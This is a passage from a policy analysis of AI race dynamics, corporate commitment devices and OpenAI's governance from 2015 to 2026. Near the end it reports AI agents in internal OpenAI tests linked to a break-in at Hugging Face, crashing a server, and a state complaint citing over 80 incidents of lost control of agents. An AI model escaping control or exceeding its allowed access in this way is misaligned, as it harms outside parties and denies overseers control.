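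But suppose the company that releases first would later have 70 percent of the market instead of half. There is a 64 percent chance that both products are safe, so the extra share is worth $128 million on average, and the company releases early. If releasing first would bring only 60 percent, the extra share would be worth $64 million on average, and the company would wait for the tests.

Choi and colleagues also find that competition, which is usually said to make companies hurry, can make them too slow to release a model. If tests are poor and the companies use similar technology, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This finding does not necessarily apply to building a model.

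### Whether safety costs speed

Competition can punish a careful developer mainly because safety work can delay releases. Some safety work helps the product, but testing takes time. In April 2025 eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing and that, according to sources, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester said in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

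The change is in the direction the race models predict, and people close to the work blamed competition. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, since developers may have learned from earlier models which tests matter, but the sources did say that testing had become less thorough. OpenAI has described giving outside testers early versions of models, including some with fewer safeguards, to make dangerous abilities easier to find. This addresses concerns about what testers can access more than concerns about how much time they have. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a developer can still wait when it thinks the danger is serious enough.

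Requiring more safety work may help less than it seems. In Gan's model, forcing every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster, diverting computing power from serving customers to do so.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Drug companies also gain by launching early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think this is mainly because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a complicated model is, and even its developer may not know. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

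Customers will pay for some kinds of safety more readily than others. A bank has good reason to choose a model that doesn't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model less likely to help someone start a pandemic, because its own purchase would barely change the risk it faces. Some customers see safeguards as a defect, as the complaints about Claude's refusals showed.

Lawsuits could fill part of this gap, but they do little to deter the very largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it has. In Choi and colleagues' model, a single company whose customers benefit by twice as much as it earns in profit should pay for a third of the harm, because it receives only a third of the benefit. If the company has a competitor, even this level of liability may not prevent an early release.

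### When companies can cooperate

Companies can compete on products and still agree on a minimum level of care. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make this more likely: trust that others will cooperate, large gains if everyone cooperates, small losses for a company that is careful when others are not, small gains for one that cheats, and large losses if everyone cheats.

In the two-firm example, trust alone isn't enough, because A gets 2 more by going fast even if it is certain that B will be careful. But if regulation or bad publicity cut what A gets from going fast against a careful rival from 8 to 5, A would be careful as long as it thought B was at least 67 percent likely to be careful too. If a company that was careful alone also got 2 instead of 1, perhaps because some customers rewarded it, 50 percent would be enough. So a measure that is too weak by itself to make a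 company careful may still help by reducing how much trust the company needs.

Cooperation is also easier to sustain when the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each is careful until the other cheats, then fast in every later round. With the original numbers, a company that cheats gains 2 once and loses 3 in each later round, so cooperation can last if the chance of another round is always at least 40 percent. A company that expects one breakthrough to end the race has less reason to cooperate, because its rival may never get a chance to retaliate.

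In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, both may race at full speed, and two equally advanced firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. When the risk is high enough, they don't race forever. In some cases, equally advanced firms both pause while their models are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race once the models are far beyond it. The best time for a joint pause may therefore be early, when there is less evidence to persuade anyone of the danger.

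Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to slow down together. This is compatible with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safer, because the teams in that model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn about each other. Companies that can respond can reward a rival's restraint if they know about it, so Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown would need some way to check that everyone had slowed down.

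## Whether such structures have held in other industries

Race models can show what a binding commitment would do, but not which commitments bind in practice. Older industries have tried pledges, shared codes, special legal forms and independent boards, some of them for decades. The stronger measures have generally worked better, but hardly any of the organisations that used them needed money as quickly as an AI company does.

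### A pledge with nothing behind it

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement from their association, the Business Roundtable, that promised to deliver value to workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, examined more than 600 documents from the 128 listed US companies among the signatories to see what changed over the next two years.

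The companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, which promised to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders, changed very little. After signing, 105 of them updated their governance guidelines, which set out whom the board should serve. Nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Shareholders asked 26 companies to act on the statement, and all 26 opposed the proposals, mostly on the grounds that signing hadn't required any changes. Most of the guidelines called for directors to own company stock or take part of their pay in it, and none tied their pay to how workers or communities fared.

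This evidence is indirect, because a company could treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. Two studies of conduct had conflicting results. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found no sign that signatories had favoured stakeholders before or after signing. Signatories also broke environmental rules more often than their peers. *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had better social and environmental ratings, which kept improving for workers and communities. Such ratings depend partly on what companies disclose about themselves, so the record of violations probably deserves more weight.

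Dammann and Lawrence think the statement helped investors tell sincere executives from insincere ones, not that it forced anyone to act differently. Suppose that signing brings $5 million of goodwill and that getting caught acting against the statement costs $20 million. An executive who shares the statement's values and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught expects to lose $2 million, so signing is worthwhile. One who doesn't share them and has a 50 percent chance expects to lose $10 million and should refuse. A pledge can therefore predict behaviour without changing it. Recruits may likewise learn something true about an AI company from its safety pledge, but that doesn't mean the pledge would stop the company from changing course.

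### The chemical industry's code

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

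King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care code on 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, using a federal register of toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and tracked each plant's emissions against the level expected for its size and type. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction that the code had not caused.

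Companies chose whether to join, so members are hard to compare with non-members. Members may have had pollution that was harder to cut, and their slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring in its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then polluted more, the code would be a more plausible cause.

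Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. The exact figure is uncertain because their earlier draft found no average effect on pollution per employee, and the method can mislead if companies copy cleaner technology from one plant to another. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

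The same researchers got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent, although a different method gave only 0.66 per 100. The results probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. Members already wanted fewer explosions, and the code may have helped them learn how to achieve that. If AI is similar, shared standards will do more to stop thieves from copying models than to prevent harm to people who never deal with the company.

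From 2005 the association required outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but it would be unsurprising for certification to have little effect if nobody punishes the cheating that inspectors find.

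King and Lenox contrast the code with self-regulation in the American nuclear power industry, which by one scholar's account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The industry's institute twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of an operator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI also has only a few leading companies, which makes monitoring easier. But regulation protected nuclear operators from much of the competition that AI companies face, and the institute could report operators to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

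### Etsy and the benefit corporation

A company can also write its purpose into its legal form by becoming a benefit corporation. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was an ordinary Delaware company certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance. It was never a benefit corporation, though it is often cited as one that gave in to investors. B Lab required certified companies to adopt that form by a deadline once their state offered it, and Etsy's deadline was in 2017.

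Etsy went public in 2015 at $16 a share. By early 2017 the shares had fallen well below that price, and a hedge fund with about 2 percent of the stock publicly demanded lower costs. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and over the next two months the company cut more than a fifth of its jobs. In November the new chief executive, Josh Silverman, announced that Etsy would not change its legal form and would let its B Corp certification lapse.

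The only penalty B Lab could impose was withdrawing its certification. To keep it, Etsy would have had to ask impatient shareholders to approve a legal form that few listed companies had tried. Etsy's share price more than doubled over the following year, mainly because the business improved, so investors had little reason to miss the certification. Etsy kept some of its principles, and in 2019 it began to offset the carbon emissions from its sellers' deliveries, which it said cost less than a cent per parcel.

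Other companies have adopted such forms with their investors' support. Shareholders of Veeva, an American software company, voted almost unanimously in 2021 to turn it into a public benefit corporation. Shareholders of the French food company Danone voted by a similar margin in 2020 to write social and environmental goals into its articles under a similar French law. Activist investors then complained about Danone's weak returns, and in March 2021 the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept the legal form, but the form did not protect the executive most committed to using it.

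Abandoning public benefit status has also become easier. Delaware at first required special majorities to adopt or abandon it, but since 2020 an ordinary majority of the shares has been enough unless a company's charter requires more. In a company that keeps selling shares to raise capital, this gives the decision to the newest investors, who may have bought only for the returns.

### Ben & Jerry's

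Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 under an unusual merger agreement, which kept an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Fortune (2022) reported that, according to Ben & Jerry's, its founders had insisted that the agreement explicitly give this board authority to protect the brand. The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public break.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's, which has a board independent of its parent company, Unilever, decided to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states responded by selling their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, so the board's independence was now hurting the parent company. In 2022 Unilever got around the board's decision by selling the Israeli rights to the brand to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who could go on selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal, then settled.

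The board sued again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of suppressing statements about Gaza and planned criticism of President Trump, and of removing a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said that the chief executive had resigned. In 2025 it began auditing the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, and investigated the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' view that both steps were used to pressure the board.

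Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became independent in December 2025. New bylaws then limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years, including years already served. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), this ended the terms of three directors, including Mittal. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

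On 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that, in Castel's reading, the merger agreement did not entitle the independent directors or the foundation to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sat on the board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments for themselves.

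Five days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, notes that they have experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. But Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that the co-founder Ben Cohen considers the appointments improper and an attack on the brand's independence. A company spokesperson said the appointments ensured the governance the merger agreement requires.

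The old Ben & Jerry's Foundation lost its funding and then its office. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the foundation will suspend operations on 31 December unless it wins in court. Magnum blames Mittal for part of the conflict. In September it accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

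Even if Magnum is right about Mittal, the contract had a gap. It gave the board powers but, on Castel's reading, no way to defend most of them in the company's name. The parent could also change the rules on who could serve on the board, and it controlled the charity's money. Ben & Jerry's did not need billions in new capital, so the need for capital can't explain what happened. People who guard an AI company's mission would need their own right to sue, their own budget and protection from new eligibility rules, all in writing before any dispute began.

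### Danish companies owned by foundations

Foundations own or control many Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder typically gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow its charter. The founder can't take the shares back, and a public authority must approve important changes to the charter.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with others. The foundations kept their stakes longer than other owners did, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. According to a figure from Thomsen's research that advocates often quote, about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of others.

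That gap probably exaggerates what the foundations achieve. Founders tend to give away companies that have already succeeded, whereas the comparison group can include many young firms that were always likely to fail. Comparing firms of similar size and age helps, but it can't account for everything a founder knew about the company's prospects. Survival also doesn't show that a company is serving a purpose, since a tobacco company can last a century.

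A foundation that controls a company may use that control to make the company compete harder, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did at Novo Nordisk. The foundation holds about a quarter of the company's shares and about three-quarters of the votes. In October 2025, after Novo had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded a much larger change of directors than the board wanted. The chair and all six other independent directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chair took over.

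When Carlsberg needed capital, the foundation that controls it relaxed a rule on ownership but kept control. The foundation had been required to own a majority of the shares, which limited how many new ones the brewer could sell. In 2007 it changed its charter so that it could own as little as a quarter of the shares, provided it kept a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner, roughly $6 billion, to help pay for its part in the takeover of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

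### Central banks

Rogoff's idea of appointing a banker who dislikes inflation works only if the government can't overrule that banker. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) scored the legal and political independence of central banks in 16 rich countries and compared the scores with average inflation between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so the countries that kept inflation low did not seem to have weakened their economies by doing so.

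Sixteen countries are a small sample, and something else could explain both the laws and the inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that low inflation needs political support, above all from banks and other financial firms that lose when prices rise. In his account, where these firms are powerful, they secure an independent central bank and also defend its unpopular decisions. Once he controlled for their strength, which he measured using features of each country's banking and political systems, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. If Posen is right, copying the German law into a country without that support would achieve little.

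A president can remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, only "for cause", and the Fed pays its bills from its own income instead of asking Congress for money. President Trump tested this arrangement in 2025 when he repeatedly demanded much lower interest rates, at one point suggesting 1 percent. The Fed made no cuts until September and ended the year with its main rate between 3.5 and 3.75 percent.

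In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. Cook denied the allegation and sued, and the courts left her in office while the case continued. The Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026. That month the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened to charge him over his testimony about building renovations, and called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates. Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell, whose term as chair was due to end in May.

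The Fed's independence was a binding constraint during that period, since the president openly wanted something else and didn't get it. Posen's argument also fits the episode, because investors and senators in the president's own party objected to the pressure. The law protects sitting governors, but a president who waits for their terms to end can appoint people who agree with him.

### Enforcement, capital and measurement

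Three things might explain why some of these devices held and others didn't: an outsider who can enforce them, freedom from the need to raise capital, and a measurable goal.

| Device | Outside enforcer | Needed much new capital? | Measurable goal? | Held when costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Roundtable statement | None | Mostly not | No | Little sign of it |
| Responsible Care | None with real penalties | No | Yes, for emissions | Not for pollution |
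| Nuclear industry's institute | Federal regulator | No | Partly | Apparently |
| Etsy's certificate | B Lab, which could only withdraw it | No, but investors wanted better returns | Partly | No |
| Ben & Jerry's board | Courts, but few people could sue | No | No | For a time |
| Danish foundations | Public authority | Rarely | Control is easy to check | Mostly |
| Federal Reserve | Courts | No | Yes, for inflation | Yes, up to early 2026 |

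The first of these fits the cases best. Nuclear operators, Danish foundations and the Fed all answered to someone outside who could act, while the others faced at most a loss of reputation or a lawsuit that the right people couldn't bring. A measurable goal seems to matter less than expected. The US government published the emissions of every large chemical plant, and Responsible Care still didn't make its members cleaner than other companies. Measurement probably helps only when somebody acts on the result. Seven well-known cases can't fully separate the causes, though, partly because the organisations with a strong enforcer also tended to face less competition.

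None of the devices that held were tested by a need for capital as large as AI's. Even Carlsberg's share sale raised less than a tenth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its own. Suppose a foundation owns all of a company worth $10 billion, and its shares carry ten votes each while new shares carry one. If the company sells $40 billion of new shares, the foundation's stake falls to 20 percent, but it still has 71 percent of the votes. If the company then sells another $150 billion at the same share price, the foundation has 5 percent of the shares and 34 percent of the votes, so it has lost control even though no one broke a rule.

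Founders can protect a foundation's control from dilution by giving it a right to elect directors that doesn't depend on how many shares it holds, like the one Anthropic's trust has. But new investors can still refuse to buy shares until the company gives up that right, and a company that can't pay for its next model without them is in a poor position to say no.

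## OpenAI: whether nonprofit control survived the need for capital

OpenAI's investors came close to making that demand in 2024. A charity controlled the company, and some of the money OpenAI was raising depended on a restructuring. The original plan would have ended the charity's control. A year earlier, the charity's directors had lost a fight with the company's staff and its biggest investor. But the charity still appoints the company's board, largely because two state officials insisted on it.

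### A charity takes on investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted it to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In April 2018 it published a Charter promising that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

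In the race models, keeping this promise would make AI safer by removing a competitor and reducing the enmity between teams. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, notes that the promise is still in the Charter and that OpenAI has given little indication of how it now views that promise. The group also cites an interview in which Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI is that close, its nearest rivals may be too, but it is still competing with all of them. OpenAI can reply that none of them is ahead, or that none is careful enough, so it hasn't clearly broken the promise.

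By 2019 OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars, far more than donors were giving. It set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and it warned all of them that its duty to the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

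Like the Windfall Clause, the cap cost investors nothing unless the company succeeded on an enormous scale. The cap could also be changed. The press reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let it rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would increase a limit of 100 times to about 620 times after ten years.

### November 2023

The nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's chief executive at any time, and Microsoft had no seat on it. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used this power to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

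Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return, and the directors looked for alternatives, including a merger with Anthropic that did not go ahead. On Sunday night they appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

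Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman didn't get his board seat back until March 2024, after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

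No court found the dismissal invalid. The directors had the right to choose who ran the company, but they could not make anyone work for it. The staff could leave with most of what made OpenAI valuable, and Microsoft had the computers they would need and rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Its offer to hire them therefore removed most of what normally makes it hard to leave. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a high price, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed.

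The directors could have held out. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. But if nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research without a nonprofit overseeing them, so holding out might have achieved very little.

The investigation attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode was not simply a victory of money over safety. The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had not prepared Microsoft or the staff, and for days they gave no explanation that might have won people over. A board that dismissed a chief executive over a documented danger might keep more of its researchers. The crisis also left the nonprofit's legal powers unchanged, although most of the directors who had used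 them left the board.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work. OpenAI said in December that investors were willing to back it but, at this scale of investment, wanted conventional shares and a less unusual structure.

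Investors had also set deadlines for the restructuring. According to press reports, those who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, that could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year.

Musk was already suing, and former employees and a coalition of California nonprofits also objected. The coalition's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California's attorney general to ensure that OpenAI's charitable assets went to independent nonprofits. When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state's regulators had similarly demanded independent foundations funded at the full value of the assets. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter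 to the attorney general that it was complying with the law and that many of the petition's legal arguments failed when the facts were fairly stated.

Unlike the objectors, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with Rob Bonta in California.

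On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings says that she and Bonta prompted the change, and OpenAI also credited its talks with them. The need for capital had produced the original plan, but the investors' deadlines probably strengthened the two officials' position. OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars if a lawsuit delayed the restructuring past December, so agreeing to conditions was cheaper than fighting.

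### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, and Microsoft about 27 percent.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit's board | No longer with the nonprofit | Foundation appoints the company's directors |
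| Limit on investors' returns | 100 times for the first investors | None | None |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares | About 26% of the shares |
| Safety decisions | Nonprofit's board | Company's board | Company's directors may consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can halt releases |

Whether the Foundation gained or lost by giving up the cap depends on how much money OpenAI eventually distributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old caps would have let investors and staff take $500 billion in total. If the company distributes $600 billion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the caps and gets $156 billion with a 26 percent stake. If the company distributes $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion and now gets $1.3 trillion. In this example, the nonprofit does worse under the new arrangement once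 distributions exceed about $676 billion. The Foundation therefore gave up the most in the case the cap was designed for, where one company captures a large part of the world's wealth.

The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept much of its control. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company's mission to be identical to the Foundation's. On safety and security, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance those interests against other interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and at least one other Foundation director must also be off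 it within a year.

The memorandum is a contract that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over it. But it more often gives California a right to information than a right to block a decision. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own powers. The attorney general could use that time to persuade OpenAI not to proceed or to find legal grounds to sue.

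The Charter's promise to assist a rival got less protection. California requires the company to publish the Charter. Delaware's version adds that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, but neither document explains when OpenAI would have to stop competing.

The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission" but also a substantial improvement on that plan.

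### The Class N share

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26 percent stake. As long as it holds this stock, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, merge, sell major assets or, in most cases, create other shares that can vote for directors. New investors can therefore dilute the Foundation's stake without reducing its control.

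Aguilar and Bracy (July 2026) criticised this arrangement in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, writing on behalf of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. They pointed out that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board, and that the company's articles don't define the "safety and security" decisions over which the Foundation has authority. The coalition asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose these risks fully before selling shares to the public.

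This is a reasonable complaint for investors, since people with no money in the company could make decisions that reduce its value. Someone who wants the Foundation to put safety first might prefer that it have no money in the company. A safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by $50 billion would now cost the Foundation $13 billion it could have spent on curing diseases. If it sold its shares and kept Class N, it would no longer have that reason to hesitate.

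A more serious weakness is that the Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock, and nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. The report card also alleges conflicts of interest among the Foundation's directors. For example, about two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes.

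Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI risk, is one of the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. He joined the board and its safety committee in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second such director. According to Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the appointment, Christiano wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation was evidently willing to appoint someone who publicly disagrees with the company, but he and Kolter can't outvote the other nine directors.

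### Musk's lawsuit

Musk argued that OpenAI and Altman had abandoned the founding mission for commercial gain. OpenAI answered that it could not have paid for advanced AI as a traditional nonprofit, and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was involved. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Musk's $150 billion claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

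The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise to its donors. But it shows that a private lawsuit is an unreliable way to enforce a charity's purpose, because the claim can fail for being filed too late before anyone rules on the promise. OpenAI had disclosed very little about how the Foundation uses its powers, and the trial made some evidence of this public.

### How the safety committee has used its power

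The most important evidence came from Kolter, who testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its questions had held up others. He also said there had been no pushback. If the company would otherwise have released those models sooner, the committee constrained it on those occasions.

Kolter's testimony leaves out which models were delayed, for how long, and what the delays cost the company. The committee had much the same authority from September 2024, so the delays may predate the new structure. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee never asked it to give up much. A two-week delay that nobody minded would be only weak evidence about what would happen if the committee blocked a major product for six months.

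The committee oversees development as well as release, and the July break-in at Hugging Face tested its authority over development, since there was no release to halt. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an internal test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed such tests three days later. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these warnings, but later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

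The committee may also lack the staff to find out such things for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

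Both attorneys general have continued to press OpenAI. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served an investigative subpoena on the company. On 16 November California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses them of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. California based its claims on general business and nuisance law, so the case may not show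 whether a court would enforce the 2025 memorandum.

### What capital actually required

A sceptic could read this history as a series of retreats from nonprofit control. OpenAI was a charity until it needed investors. It then capped their profits, but dropped the cap when they wanted more. Its board lost control of the chief executive when the staff and Microsoft objected. On this reading, the Foundation's remaining powers have lasted because nobody has yet needed to remove them.

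On the other reading, outside officials preserved a real part of the original structure. OpenAI had planned in detail to end the nonprofit's control, and investors had made money conditional on a restructuring, yet the company still had to back down. SoftBank later paid its full investment into a company whose directors the Foundation appoints. Investors therefore needed to remove the cap on their returns more than they needed to end the nonprofit's control, or at least they were willing to settle for removing the cap.

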